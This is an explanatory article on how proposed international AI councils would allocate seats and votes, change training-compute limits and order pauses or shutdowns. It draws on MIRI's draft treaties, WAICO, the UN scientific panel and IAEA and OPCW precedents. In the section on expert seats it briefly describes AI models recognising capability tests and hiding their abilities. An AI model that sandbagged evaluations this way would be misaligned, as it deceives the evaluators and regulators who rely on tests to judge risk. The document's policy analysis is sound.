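# International governing councils for AI: who gets a seat, and how many votes it takes to change the limits or order a shutdown

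## What a governing council for AI would decide, and which bodies exist

A governing council for AI would be an international body of limited size that makes binding decisions on how companies and governments build and run advanced AI systems. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have proposed designs for one, ranging from a few sentences to draft treaties. The designs borrow heavily from older organisations, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). No international organisation can yet shut down an AI system, so any judgement of how an AI council would behave has to rest on draft texts, voting theory and the record of those older bodies.

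### The decisions at issue

A council would start by setting an operating limit, meaning a rule on what AI developers may build or run. Most proposals cap the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the additions and multiplications performed by the developer's specialised chips. The count is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the time they ran. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.

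The council would then have to change the limit from time to time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a limit that blocks dangerous systems one year may allow them two years later. New safety methods could also make a limit stricter than it needs to be. Members who agreed on the original limit may disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

Ordering a system stopped differs from changing the limits because the order applies to one developer and may be urgent. A pause is a reversible order to stop training or running a system. Decommissioning is permanent. The developer shuts the system down and destroys or locks away its parameters, the stored numbers that make up the trained model. The council would depend on others to carry out either order, most likely the government of the country where the data centre is located or the company is based.

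Most designs divide this work among several bodies. A technical secretariat, made up of permanent staff, would gather data, carry out inspections and report. Suppose its inspectors find a training run well above the cap. An advisory panel of scientists might estimate how dangerous the resulting model could be, but its opinion would not be binding. The political council, made up mostly or wholly of governments, would vote on whether to order a stop, and the secretariat would then check that the developer had obeyed. Much of the confusion about "international AI bodies" comes from treating advisory panels as councils.

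### Seats, votes and defaults

A seat is a place on the council, normally with a vote. A simple majority is more than half of the votes cast, and a supermajority is any larger required share short of unanimity. If a council has 15 members with one vote each and all of them vote, a motion needs eight votes under a simple majority rule and ten under a two-thirds rule. Under the two-thirds rule, six members are enough to block a motion, so the blocking minority is six.

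Attendance changes how many votes are needed. The quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for a vote to count. If the quorum is ten and only ten of the 15 members attend, two-thirds of those present is seven votes, so fewer than half of the council's members can pass a decision.

Some bodies give certain members a veto, the power to stop a decision alone. The best-known vetoes belong to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Consensus gives every member this power. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), members reach consensus when nobody present formally objects, as the South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains, so a member who dislikes a proposal can either object and stop it or stay silent and let it through. WTO rules allow a vote if consensus fails, and they let members adopt official interpretations of the trade agreements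 by a three-fourths majority.

The default, what happens if the council fails to decide, can matter as much as the voting rule. Suppose decisions need two-thirds of the 15 members, and nine want to keep a training cap while six want to end it. If the cap expires each December unless the council renews it, the nine fall one vote short and the cap ends. If the cap stays until the council repeals it, the six fall four votes short and it remains in force.

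Legitimacy can mean either a council's right to decide for others or the belief among those affected that it has that right. Deadlock is a council's failure to make a decision that most members want or that the situation requires. Capture occurs when one interest uses a council to serve itself against the council's purpose.

### From an "IAEA for AI" to draft treaties

The phrase "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, spread in 2023. In May of that year, three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the most powerful AI projects would probably need an international authority like the IAEA, with power to inspect systems and restrict their deployment. A month later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported an agency modelled on the IAEA. The IAEA itself has a Board of Governors with 35 member states, which cannot close a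 reactor. When the board finds that a country has broken its safeguards obligations, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

Lewis Ho and colleagues brought some order to the discussion in July 2023 with *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which separated four models:

- a commission to build expert agreement on the risks and opportunities of AI
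- a governance organisation to set international standards, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance
- a public-private collaborative to spread access to advanced AI
- a joint project for safety research

Only the governance organisation would need anything like a governing council, and Ho and colleagues did not draft its voting rules. In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but advised against creating an international AI agency for the time being.

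The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to halt the race to AI systems more capable than humans, published a detailed draft treaty in September 2025 alongside a book by two of its leaders. Under *Article III*, on the book's website If Anyone Builds It, the parties would found an International Superintelligence Agency with a Conference, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, nearly the same names as the OPCW's three organs. All parties would sit in the Conference, which would settle overall policy, adopt the budget, elect the members of the smaller Executive Council, and revise the treaty's annexes when the Council recommended it. Treaty drafters commonly use annexes for technical detail that will need frequent change, so many disputes over limits would end up in this two-step procedure. MIRI's researchers published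 a fuller agreement that November, built around a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, started from a different model, a jointly owned AI project in which some states' votes would weigh more than others'.

### What the United Nations has set up

The UN took the route that its advisory body had recommended. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 (cited here in its Russian version, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025), which sets the terms of reference for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish assessments. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others meet to exchange views. Neither body can issue an order to a state or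 a company. Military AI, where states guard their freedom most closely, is outside their remit. A late draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both to the non-military domain.

The dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks neither body is likely to produce binding rules. Magliveras (2026) adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

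### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further in building an institution, though not one with power over AI systems. The Chinese government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

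Eight more states signed within about two weeks, bringing the total to 37. *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (CCTV News, 2026) lists them as Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the current official figure, 38, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, so one more country presumably joined between August and early November.

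WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kenya. India's World, a foreign-affairs magazine, says that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country is among them and that none is likely to join. Guterres attended the launch. In a speech that Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." WAICO is open to every state, but without the United States as a member it has no authority over several of the world's leading AI developers.

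Searches in Chinese, English and Russian found no public copy of WAICO's founding agreement. The best substitute is Magliveras's article-by-article account. The agreement provides for a Secretariat and a Council, which makes the decisions and can create subsidiary bodies. The Council's annual plenary session elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The quorum is two-thirds of all member states, so every member evidently has a place in the plenary. This makes the Council closer to MIRI's Conference of all parties than to a small executive body. Magliveras reports no seats reserved for particular states and no vetoes.

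The Council decides by consensus. If the members have exhausted every effort and still cannot agree, a draft decision passes with two-thirds of those present and voting. This fallback weakens the power of a lone objector, who can delay a decision but cannot prevent it for good. How many votes the fallback takes depends on how many states have joined and how many attend:

| Member states | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
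|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that everyone present votes yes or no. On that assumption, Magliveras's figures of 13 votes for an organisation of 29 members and one vote for an organisation of three are each one vote too low. They are correct if one member abstains and abstentions do not count as votes, which is how the UN General Assembly counts. WAICO's rules of procedure will presumably settle whether abstentions count. With 38 members and low attendance, 18 states could bind the other 20, and nine could block a decision.

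The table includes a row for three members because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO might start as little more than a bilateral arrangement. The early members would have real power over how the organization develops, since the Council adopts the financial regulations, sets the scale of contributions and approves applications from states that want to join.

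On 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved China's ratification of the agreement in a one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily published as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry's spokesperson spoke of China "taking the lead to ratify". If no other state had ratified before it, the agreement still needed two more ratifications to take effect. The organisation's leadership and governance were also not yet settled after the signing, according to SESEC's bulletin for European standards bodies, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

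Member states will pay WAICO annual contributions on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes plus an extra one for the least developed countries. Corporations, individuals and other organisations may also contribute if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. A state that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes what it has not paid.

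The AI functions that Magliveras lists for the Council are cooperative and cover only civilian AI. Members would match supply with demand for AI, help each other build capacity, encourage open-source development, and coordinate their strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks binding principles could grow out of this work without a new treaty. That is conceivable, but the list includes no power to cap training or order a system to stop.

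The table sets WAICO beside the other main designs. The IAEA is included because so many proposals start from it.

| Design | Who has seats | How it decides | Power to stop an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 member states | Simple majority; two-thirds on some questions | None; it reports nuclear breaches to the Security Council |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publishes assessments that bind nobody | None |
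| WAICO Council | All member states | Consensus, failing that two-thirds of those present and voting | None among its listed functions |
| MIRI draft, September 2025 | All parties in the Conference, which elects an Executive Council | For annexes, the Executive Council recommends and the Conference adopts | The agency would implement the treaty and verify compliance |
| Forethought proposal | States that share in a joint AI project | Weighted votes | Over the project's own systems |

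## Regional seats and seats reserved for powerful states

Every member of WAICO has a seat in its Council. A council smaller than the full membership has to leave some states out, and its drafters usually combine regional quotas with reserved seats to decide which states are included. A regional quota is a fixed number of seats for each geographic group of states. A reserved seat belongs to a named state, or to whichever state meets a set criterion, and its holder does not have to win a competitive election.

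### The case for each kind of seat

No AI council has yet had to divide its seats, so the best evidence comes from the IAEA, whose members have argued about theirs for seventy years. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs those negotiations from the agency's archives.

Supporters of reserved seats argue that some states can wreck an agreement by staying out of it. A cap on training would achieve little if the United States or China refused to join. Reserved seats also keep the states with the most technical experience on the council year after year. India accepted this argument in 1969, when its delegate spoke of the need for the most advanced nuclear states to take part "directly and continuously" in the IAEA's work.

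In 1956, however, India warned that a board dominated by a few industrialised countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. The states with the most to gain from a technology would supervise themselves, and all other states would bear the consequences.

Regional quotas protect states that would lose an open election, and at the IAEA a written quota did this much better than an informal understanding. The agency's original Statute provided for ten elected seats, one for each area except North America and three open to any area. Some delegations believed they had an unwritten agreement that Africa and the Middle East, then a single area, would get one of the open seats as well as its own. In the first election, in 1957, Egypt won the area's own seat, but Morocco failed to win an open one. Four years later, the IAEA's General Conference voted to guarantee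 the area three seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African country. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which a few members called "second-class membership". The guarantee took effect in 1963, and Congo and Morocco both had seats that autumn.

### MIRI's council of fifteen

Under MIRI's September 2025 draft, as published on If Anyone Builds It, the Executive Council would have 15 members with one vote each. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Conference of all parties would elect the other ten members by "equitable geographic representation" for two-year terms, filling half of those seats each year.

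Ten members make a quorum. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing or recalling the agency's Director-General takes a two-thirds majority. The full version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also requires two-thirds to exempt uses such as medical technology from the training limits.

None of the permanent members has a veto. The ten elected members can win a simple-majority or a two-thirds vote without them, because ten votes are two-thirds even when all 15 members vote. The elected members can also meet without the permanent members, because ten is exactly a quorum. The permanent members need three elected members to win a simple majority and one to block a two-thirds decision.

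However, if the permanent members walk out and a single elected member is absent, only nine members remain and the council cannot act. A two-thirds vote that all five permanent members opposed would also fail if one elected member defected.

The ten elected states would rarely vote together against all five powers, since several of them would be allies of one power or another. Even so, the United States, which is used to having a veto on the Security Council, would have to accept that other countries could tighten the limits on American companies over its objection.

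The choice of these five states is also open to question. They owe their permanent seats to the settlement of 1945, and three of them are well behind the United States and China in AI. Pakistan made a similar proposal to IAEA members in 1969, suggesting permanent seats for the nuclear-weapon states. The proposal found little support, and members kept technical advancement as the criterion, which different states could meet over time.

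### Dividing ten seats among five regions

MIRI's draft leaves the regional split to an Annex A, and its drafters say they did not flesh out all the annexes. The natural starting point is the five regional groups that UN members already use for elections. Africa has 54 states, Asia-Pacific 54, Eastern Europe 23, and Latin America and the Caribbean 33. The Western European and Others Group, which includes Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Turkey, has 28 members, or 29 with the United States, which is formally an observer but counts as part of the group in elections.

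The table divides the ten elected seats in three ways: equally, by number of states and by population. It leaves out the five permanent members because they already have seats. The populations are approximate figures for 2025.

| Group | States | People (billions) | Equal shares | By number of states | By population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 1.55 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 53 | 3.30 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
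| Eastern Europe | 22 | 0.19 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Western Europe and Others | 26 | 0.47 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 188 | 6.18 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Dividing ten seats by number of states gives one seat for every 18.8 of the 188 states. Africa's share, with 54 states, equals 2.87 seats, so it first gets two. After every group has received its whole seats, three are left over, and they go to the groups with the largest remaining fractions: Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America. The population column uses the same method, with one seat for every 618 million people.

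Giving each regional group the same number of elected seats would favour the two European-centred groups. Eastern Europe would have one seat for every 11 states, and Africa one for every 27. If seats were allocated by number of states, the European-centred groups would lose one each, and Africa and Asia-Pacific would gain one each. Allocating them by population would give Asia-Pacific half of the elected seats and Eastern Europe none. India has enough people for more than two of those seats but could fill only one. If the permanent members' populations were also counted, Asia-Pacific would gain a sixth seat and Africa would lose one.

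Counting the permanent members in their regional groups makes the effect on votes clearer. China belongs to Asia-Pacific, Russia to Eastern Europe, and the other three to Western Europe and Others.

| Votes on the full council of 15 | Equal shares | By number of states | By population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America together | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe and Western Europe and Others together | 8 | 6 | 5 |

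If the groups have equal shares of the seats, the European-centred ones together have a bare majority. If seats follow the number of states, they lose the majority but can still block a two-thirds decision. If seats follow population, they lose that blocking power too. Russia and the United States would seldom vote together, so these totals do not predict how votes would go. They do suggest that the annex MIRI left open could cause more trouble than the rest of the article.

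In 1988, an IAEA working group with a similar problem tried dividing seats by number of states, population, nuclear power development, research capability, production of source materials such as uranium, and financial contributions. In its report, the group wrote of "the futility of adopting any single factor". Mayhew writes that in the 1990s an expert group came close to agreeing on criteria for the seats held by advanced states, but could not agree on how much weight to give each criterion.

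### From fifteen members to two

Two months after its first draft, MIRI abandoned the 15-seat council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China. Both must agree to any new measure, and either can veto a decision by the agreement's technical body.

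There is also no longer a Conference of all parties, so countries outside the council would have no vote. The council could invite selected countries to join its debates and see sensitive information. Only council members would pay for the regular budget. MIRI's later *Summary* describes a council made up "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two countries.

Scher and colleagues' main reason is that decision-making should match the distribution of power. The United States and China lead in AI, and no agreement would work without them. This is a good argument for including both countries, as the September draft also did, but a much weaker one for leaving everyone else out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably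 catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore need help from others fairly soon. Scher and colleagues expect them to win it by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, by imposing sanctions.

They also argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. Two governments can certainly negotiate faster than 15, but their consensus rule works against this advantage. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others. Two members would both agree 64% of the time, while a council of 15 would reach a simple majority more than 99% of the time and a two-thirds majority about 94% of the time. Adding members makes agreement harder if the council still needs consensus, since five members would all agree only 33% of the time. Real governments influence each other, so the gap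 between two-member consensus and a 15-member vote would be smaller, perhaps much smaller if most members followed Washington or Beijing.

A better defence of the two-member council is that neither country could be outvoted. Scher and colleagues want to give each side the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. Other organisations also protect their members from being outvoted. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review, reports that smaller organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to require unanimity. States are more willing to join when nobody can overrule them, but decisions are then slower.

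Scher and colleagues chose to leave the rest of the council's membership to negotiations, in which states such as the other permanent members of the Security Council would have bargaining power. This is sensible for a draft, but if admitting a new member counts as a new measure, the two founding members could each block new members. Washington could keep Russia out, for example, and Beijing could keep Japan out.

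The United States and China seem more likely to sign the November design, but it is much less attractive to everyone else. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, even in a country with no vote. The drafters say their council "emulates" the board that oversees nuclear safeguards, but that board has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority.

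### Where chip-making states fit

Both drafts rely on tracking the specialised chips that developers use to train AI, which makes a few smaller states unusually important. As MIRI notes, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and tools for making chips. Neither draft reserves a seat for Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan.

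In the September draft, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to compete for seats within their regions. If every state in a group took its turn, the wait between turns would be two years multiplied by the number of states and divided by the number of seats. The Netherlands would serve once every 26 years if regions had equal shares, and once every 52 years if seats followed either the number of states or population. Japan and South Korea would each serve once every 53 years with equal shares, every 35 years if seats followed the number of states, and every 21 years if they followed population. The article does not bar re-election, so influential states could probably serve more often, leaving fewer turns for others in their region.

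Taiwan is not a UN member and belongs to no regional group, so it could not stand for a regional seat unless the treaty included special arrangements.

The November draft is more flexible. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the council, a description that fits the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea well. For Taiwan, they suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

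This would bring Taiwan's factories into the system without settling its legal status. It would also place them under a technical body whose decisions Beijing could veto and in which Taiwan would have no vote. Taiwan's government would have good reason to object, and so might the United States.

The IAEA's original Statute reserved two Board seats for producers of source materials, chosen from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. Czechoslovakia and Portugal held them on the first Board. Belgium argued that without these producers "there would be no Agency". IAEA members abolished the category in an amendment that took effect in 1973, which also enlarged the group of seats for technically advanced states. An AI treaty could reserve a seat or two for the countries that lead in making chips and chip-making machines. It should define them by a criterion, since the industry may move.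 But countries that control a bottleneck already have leverage, and a guaranteed vote would give them more.

### How the IAEA and the OPCW fill their seats

Of the 35 members of the IAEA's Board of Governors, 13 hold their seats because of their nuclear technology. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced state from any of eight regions not represented among the ten, which in practice means three more. These members serve for one year and can continue indefinitely.

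The General Conference elects the other 22 members to two-year terms. Latin America has five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa have four each, and Eastern Europe has three. The Middle East and South Asia share two seats, South East Asia and the Pacific share one, and the Far East has one. The remaining two seats move among several areas in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. An elected member cannot hold the same kind of seat for two terms in a row.

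The OPCW combines technology and geography differently. According to its *Executive Council* page, the Conference of all parties elects 41 members for two-year terms, taking into account geography, the importance of the chemical industry, and political and security interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in *Article VIII The Organization*, gives Africa and Asia nine seats each, Eastern Europe five, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Western Europe and other states ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Within the regional quotas, 16 seats should as a rule go to the states with the most significant chemical industries: three in Africa, four in Asia, one in Eastern Europe, three in Latin America and five in the Western group.

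| | MIRI draft, September 2025 | IAEA Board | OPCW Executive Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total seats | 15 | 35 | 41 |
| Seats tied to power or technology | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Usual voting rule | Simple majority | Simple majority | Two-thirds on matters of substance |
| Votes needed to block a two-thirds decision if all vote | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| Could the states in the second row block it alone? | No | Yes | Yes |

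The IAEA and the OPCW both give their technologically strongest members enough seats to block a two-thirds decision. This matters more at the OPCW, where all matters of substance need two-thirds, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. At the IAEA, the rule covers only the budget and a few other questions. In 1985, Belgium said that no plan to revise the IAEA Board had any chance unless it preserved a "blocking third".

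MIRI's five permanent members would fall one vote short. A sixth reserved seat on a council of 16 would be enough, but it would make little difference to most decisions, which need only a simple majority.

The OPCW's arrangement gives powerful states less security than it appears to. The 16 industry seats are still elected, and the words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions. In November 2023, Russia failed to win re-election, although it had sat on the council since the organisation began. A country with a reserved seat under MIRI's September draft could not lose it in an election.

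Designated seats at the IAEA are closer to permanent, partly because the Board chooses who fills them. The United States said in 1969 that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". From 2015, Iran complained about the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of advanced nuclear states. But filling seats by a criterion allows a council to recognise a new power. When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board recommended an extra designated seat unanimously and without discussion.

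By then, IAEA members had already been arguing for seven years about elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. In 1999 they adopted an amendment that would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. It is still not in force because two-thirds of members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. That number rises as more countries join. MIRI's September draft avoids part of this problem by putting the regional split in an annex, although Executive Council members who stood to lose seats could vote against recommending a change.

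### Rotation, blocs and interests on AI

Rotation gives more countries a turn, but the council loses experience. A member with a two-year term may leave soon after its officials have learned how to judge an inspection report. Rotating members may also attract offers of aid in return for their votes. Countries in some regions can wait much longer for a seat than those in others. In 1977, Pakistan calculated that countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average for an IAEA seat, while those in other areas waited less than six.

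IAEA members cannot stand for a regional seat unless an area group accepts them, and no group has to. Mayhew counts 12 members that still belong to no group. Kazakhstan spent about three decades trying to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would run for a Far East seat against the Philippines, which was due to have the next turn, and the Far East group admitted it after intensive negotiations. The stalled 1999 amendment would assign every member to an area, but the list of assignments needs 90% support in both the Board and the General Conference, so any dispute about Israel or another contested member could delay it. An AI treaty could avoid years of similar delays by placing every party in a group from the start.

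A regional quota determines who gets onto a council, but not how members vote. At the IAEA, alliances often mattered more than geography. In 1961, the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies. It wanted to divide the agency's Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. During a later dispute over seats, the Board's chairman reported that opinions differed "sometimes even within a single group".

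Regions look no more united on AI. The Asia-Pacific group contains China and two close American allies, Japan and South Korea. It also includes small Pacific island states with no AI developers. Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam and Iran have signed the agreement to create WAICO, while Japan and South Korea have not. The EU's AI Act applies to 27 countries that belong to three different UN groups: 15 in the Western group, 11 in Eastern Europe, and Cyprus in Asia-Pacific. A country's view of a training cap is likely to depend more on whether it has leading developers, makes chips or mainly uses other countries' systems than on its region.

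This weakens the claim that a regional member can speak for its neighbours on AI, but not the case for giving every region a fair chance at a seat, which is what African countries wanted when they fought for quotas at the IAEA. A council could instead group countries by their role in the industry, but it would be hard to leave geography out. Belgium proposed something similar for the IAEA in 1969, with three categories of seats based on nuclear power capacity, work on the fuel cycle, and broader interests in nuclear technology. That plan still included nine geographic areas, one more than the Board already had.

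## Expert seats

A council could also give seats to individual experts, who are chosen for their knowledge and do not represent a government. Several international bodies on AI already have expert members, but none of them votes on binding limits for AI developers.

### Advising, starting a decision and voting

The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel only give advice, as do the experts who assist the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) nominated those experts. They have closer ties to governments than the UN panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity.

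Experts have more influence if they can trigger a decision. The EU has given this power to a scientific panel of 60 people, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). A majority of all members can send a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. It can demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, and the Commission can even request the model's withdrawal from the European market.

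The European Commission's AI scientific panel needs 31 votes to issue an alert, so a member's absence has the same effect as a vote against. Twenty members can authorise a colleague to ask for a developer's documents, but the AI Office may refuse the request. The Office can also pause the two-week deadline by asking for more information about an alert. The experts can therefore make officials consider a danger, but cannot make them act on it. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the members held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents involving AI models.

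A council could also let experts delay a decision. Suppose its members may not change a training cap until a panel has reported on the risks. If the panel takes a year, the old cap stays in place that long, even if every government wants a different one. This rule would delay lowering the cap as much as raising it, unless it required a report only for raising it.

Experts with votes on the council would share in the final decision, which MIRI's drafts, WAICO and the IAEA all leave to states. If five experts joined a council of 15 states, a simple majority would rise from eight votes to 11. Six states and all five experts could then outvote the other nine states.

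### The argument for expert votes

The case for giving experts votes depends on four claims: the council's questions are technical, experts judge such questions better than diplomats do, different experts make different mistakes, and the answers do not depend on anyone's values. If all four were true, expert votes would improve the council's decisions while barely weakening anyone's right to a say.

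A council would face technical questions, such as how much computation a training run used or whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. But an order to stop a widely used system would also affect the hospitals and businesses that rely on it, and it would fail if the government concerned refused to enforce it. Computer scientists have no special knowledge of either problem. ECNL (2025), a European organisation that works on non-profit law, wanted the UN's panel to include specialists in human rights, democracy, labour rights and environmental justice. Such a panel would know more as a group, but its members would often vote on questions outside their own fields.

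The claim that experts judge technical questions better is easier to defend. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. But the panel also reports that AI is outpacing earlier expert assessments and that methods for evaluating models are underdeveloped. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

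The panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That is ten months after the first report, and in that time those tasks could become roughly three to six times as long. The United Nations University (2025) also concluded that technologies like AI need faster reporting, which traditional panels have not fully developed.

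Experts who sat on a council all year could react sooner and would probably still understand a new model better than most diplomats. But diplomats can read expert advice before they vote, so giving experts votes helps only if governments would otherwise misunderstand or disregard that advice.

If experts make different mistakes, a group of them can be right even when several members are wrong. That is much less likely when they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, and the model recognises the test and hides what it can do. Forty experts who relied on the developer's results would all underestimate the danger. The UN panel reports that leading systems are getting better at hiding their abilities in this way.

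Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel's claims about AI capabilities depend heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, although its members warn about developers assessing their own systems. They also think the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some prominent members. The emphasis may still be right, but agreement among those members is weaker evidence for it than agreement among people who started with different views.

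The expert bodies also overlap in membership. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also sits on the EU's panel and is the first-named author of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UN panel cites. Funding could be another shared influence. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reports close links between the UN panel and donors who financed leading AI companies.

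The hardest claim to accept is that values do not decide the answer. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) notes that regulators typically require the yearly chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000. Engineers can estimate whether a reactor meets that standard, but engineering alone cannot show that the limit should be one in 10,000 rather than one in a million. Two scientists might likewise agree that a new AI model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of speeding up cancer research, but still disagree about whether to allow it.

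Values can also affect how experts describe the facts. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, so governments that rely on the definition may overlook their responsibility. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel's report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Someone who read the whole report would probably notice the developers' role, but laws often adopt definitions without the surrounding text.

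The UN panel's members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. This makes their advice more credible, but it would be a problem if they voted on binding limits. People who disliked a government's vote could put pressure on that government, and in a democracy they could replace it, but they would have no similar way to influence or remove an independent expert.

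The argument does support giving experts a narrower power to make binding findings of fact, such as whether a training run exceeded the cap. Governments would decide how much risk to accept and how to respond to a violation.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN panel's members synthesise existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter thematic briefs. They can therefore assess what a training cap might achieve, but not recommend one.

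The United Nations resolution that created the panel, A/RES/79/325, allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees from serving. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. A UN draft from June 2025 had no limit on nationality or affiliation and only encouraged disclosure, so negotiators tightened the rules in the last two months.

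More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates, the Inquirer reported. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 of them, about one in 65. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, despite American objections. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the 19 women and 21 men elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

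The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page gives each member's country. The table counts the members by UN regional group and shows how many of 40 places each group would have if places were allocated in proportion to its number of states.

| Regional group | Panel members | 40 places by number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 11 |
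| Eastern Europe | 3 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 7 |
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

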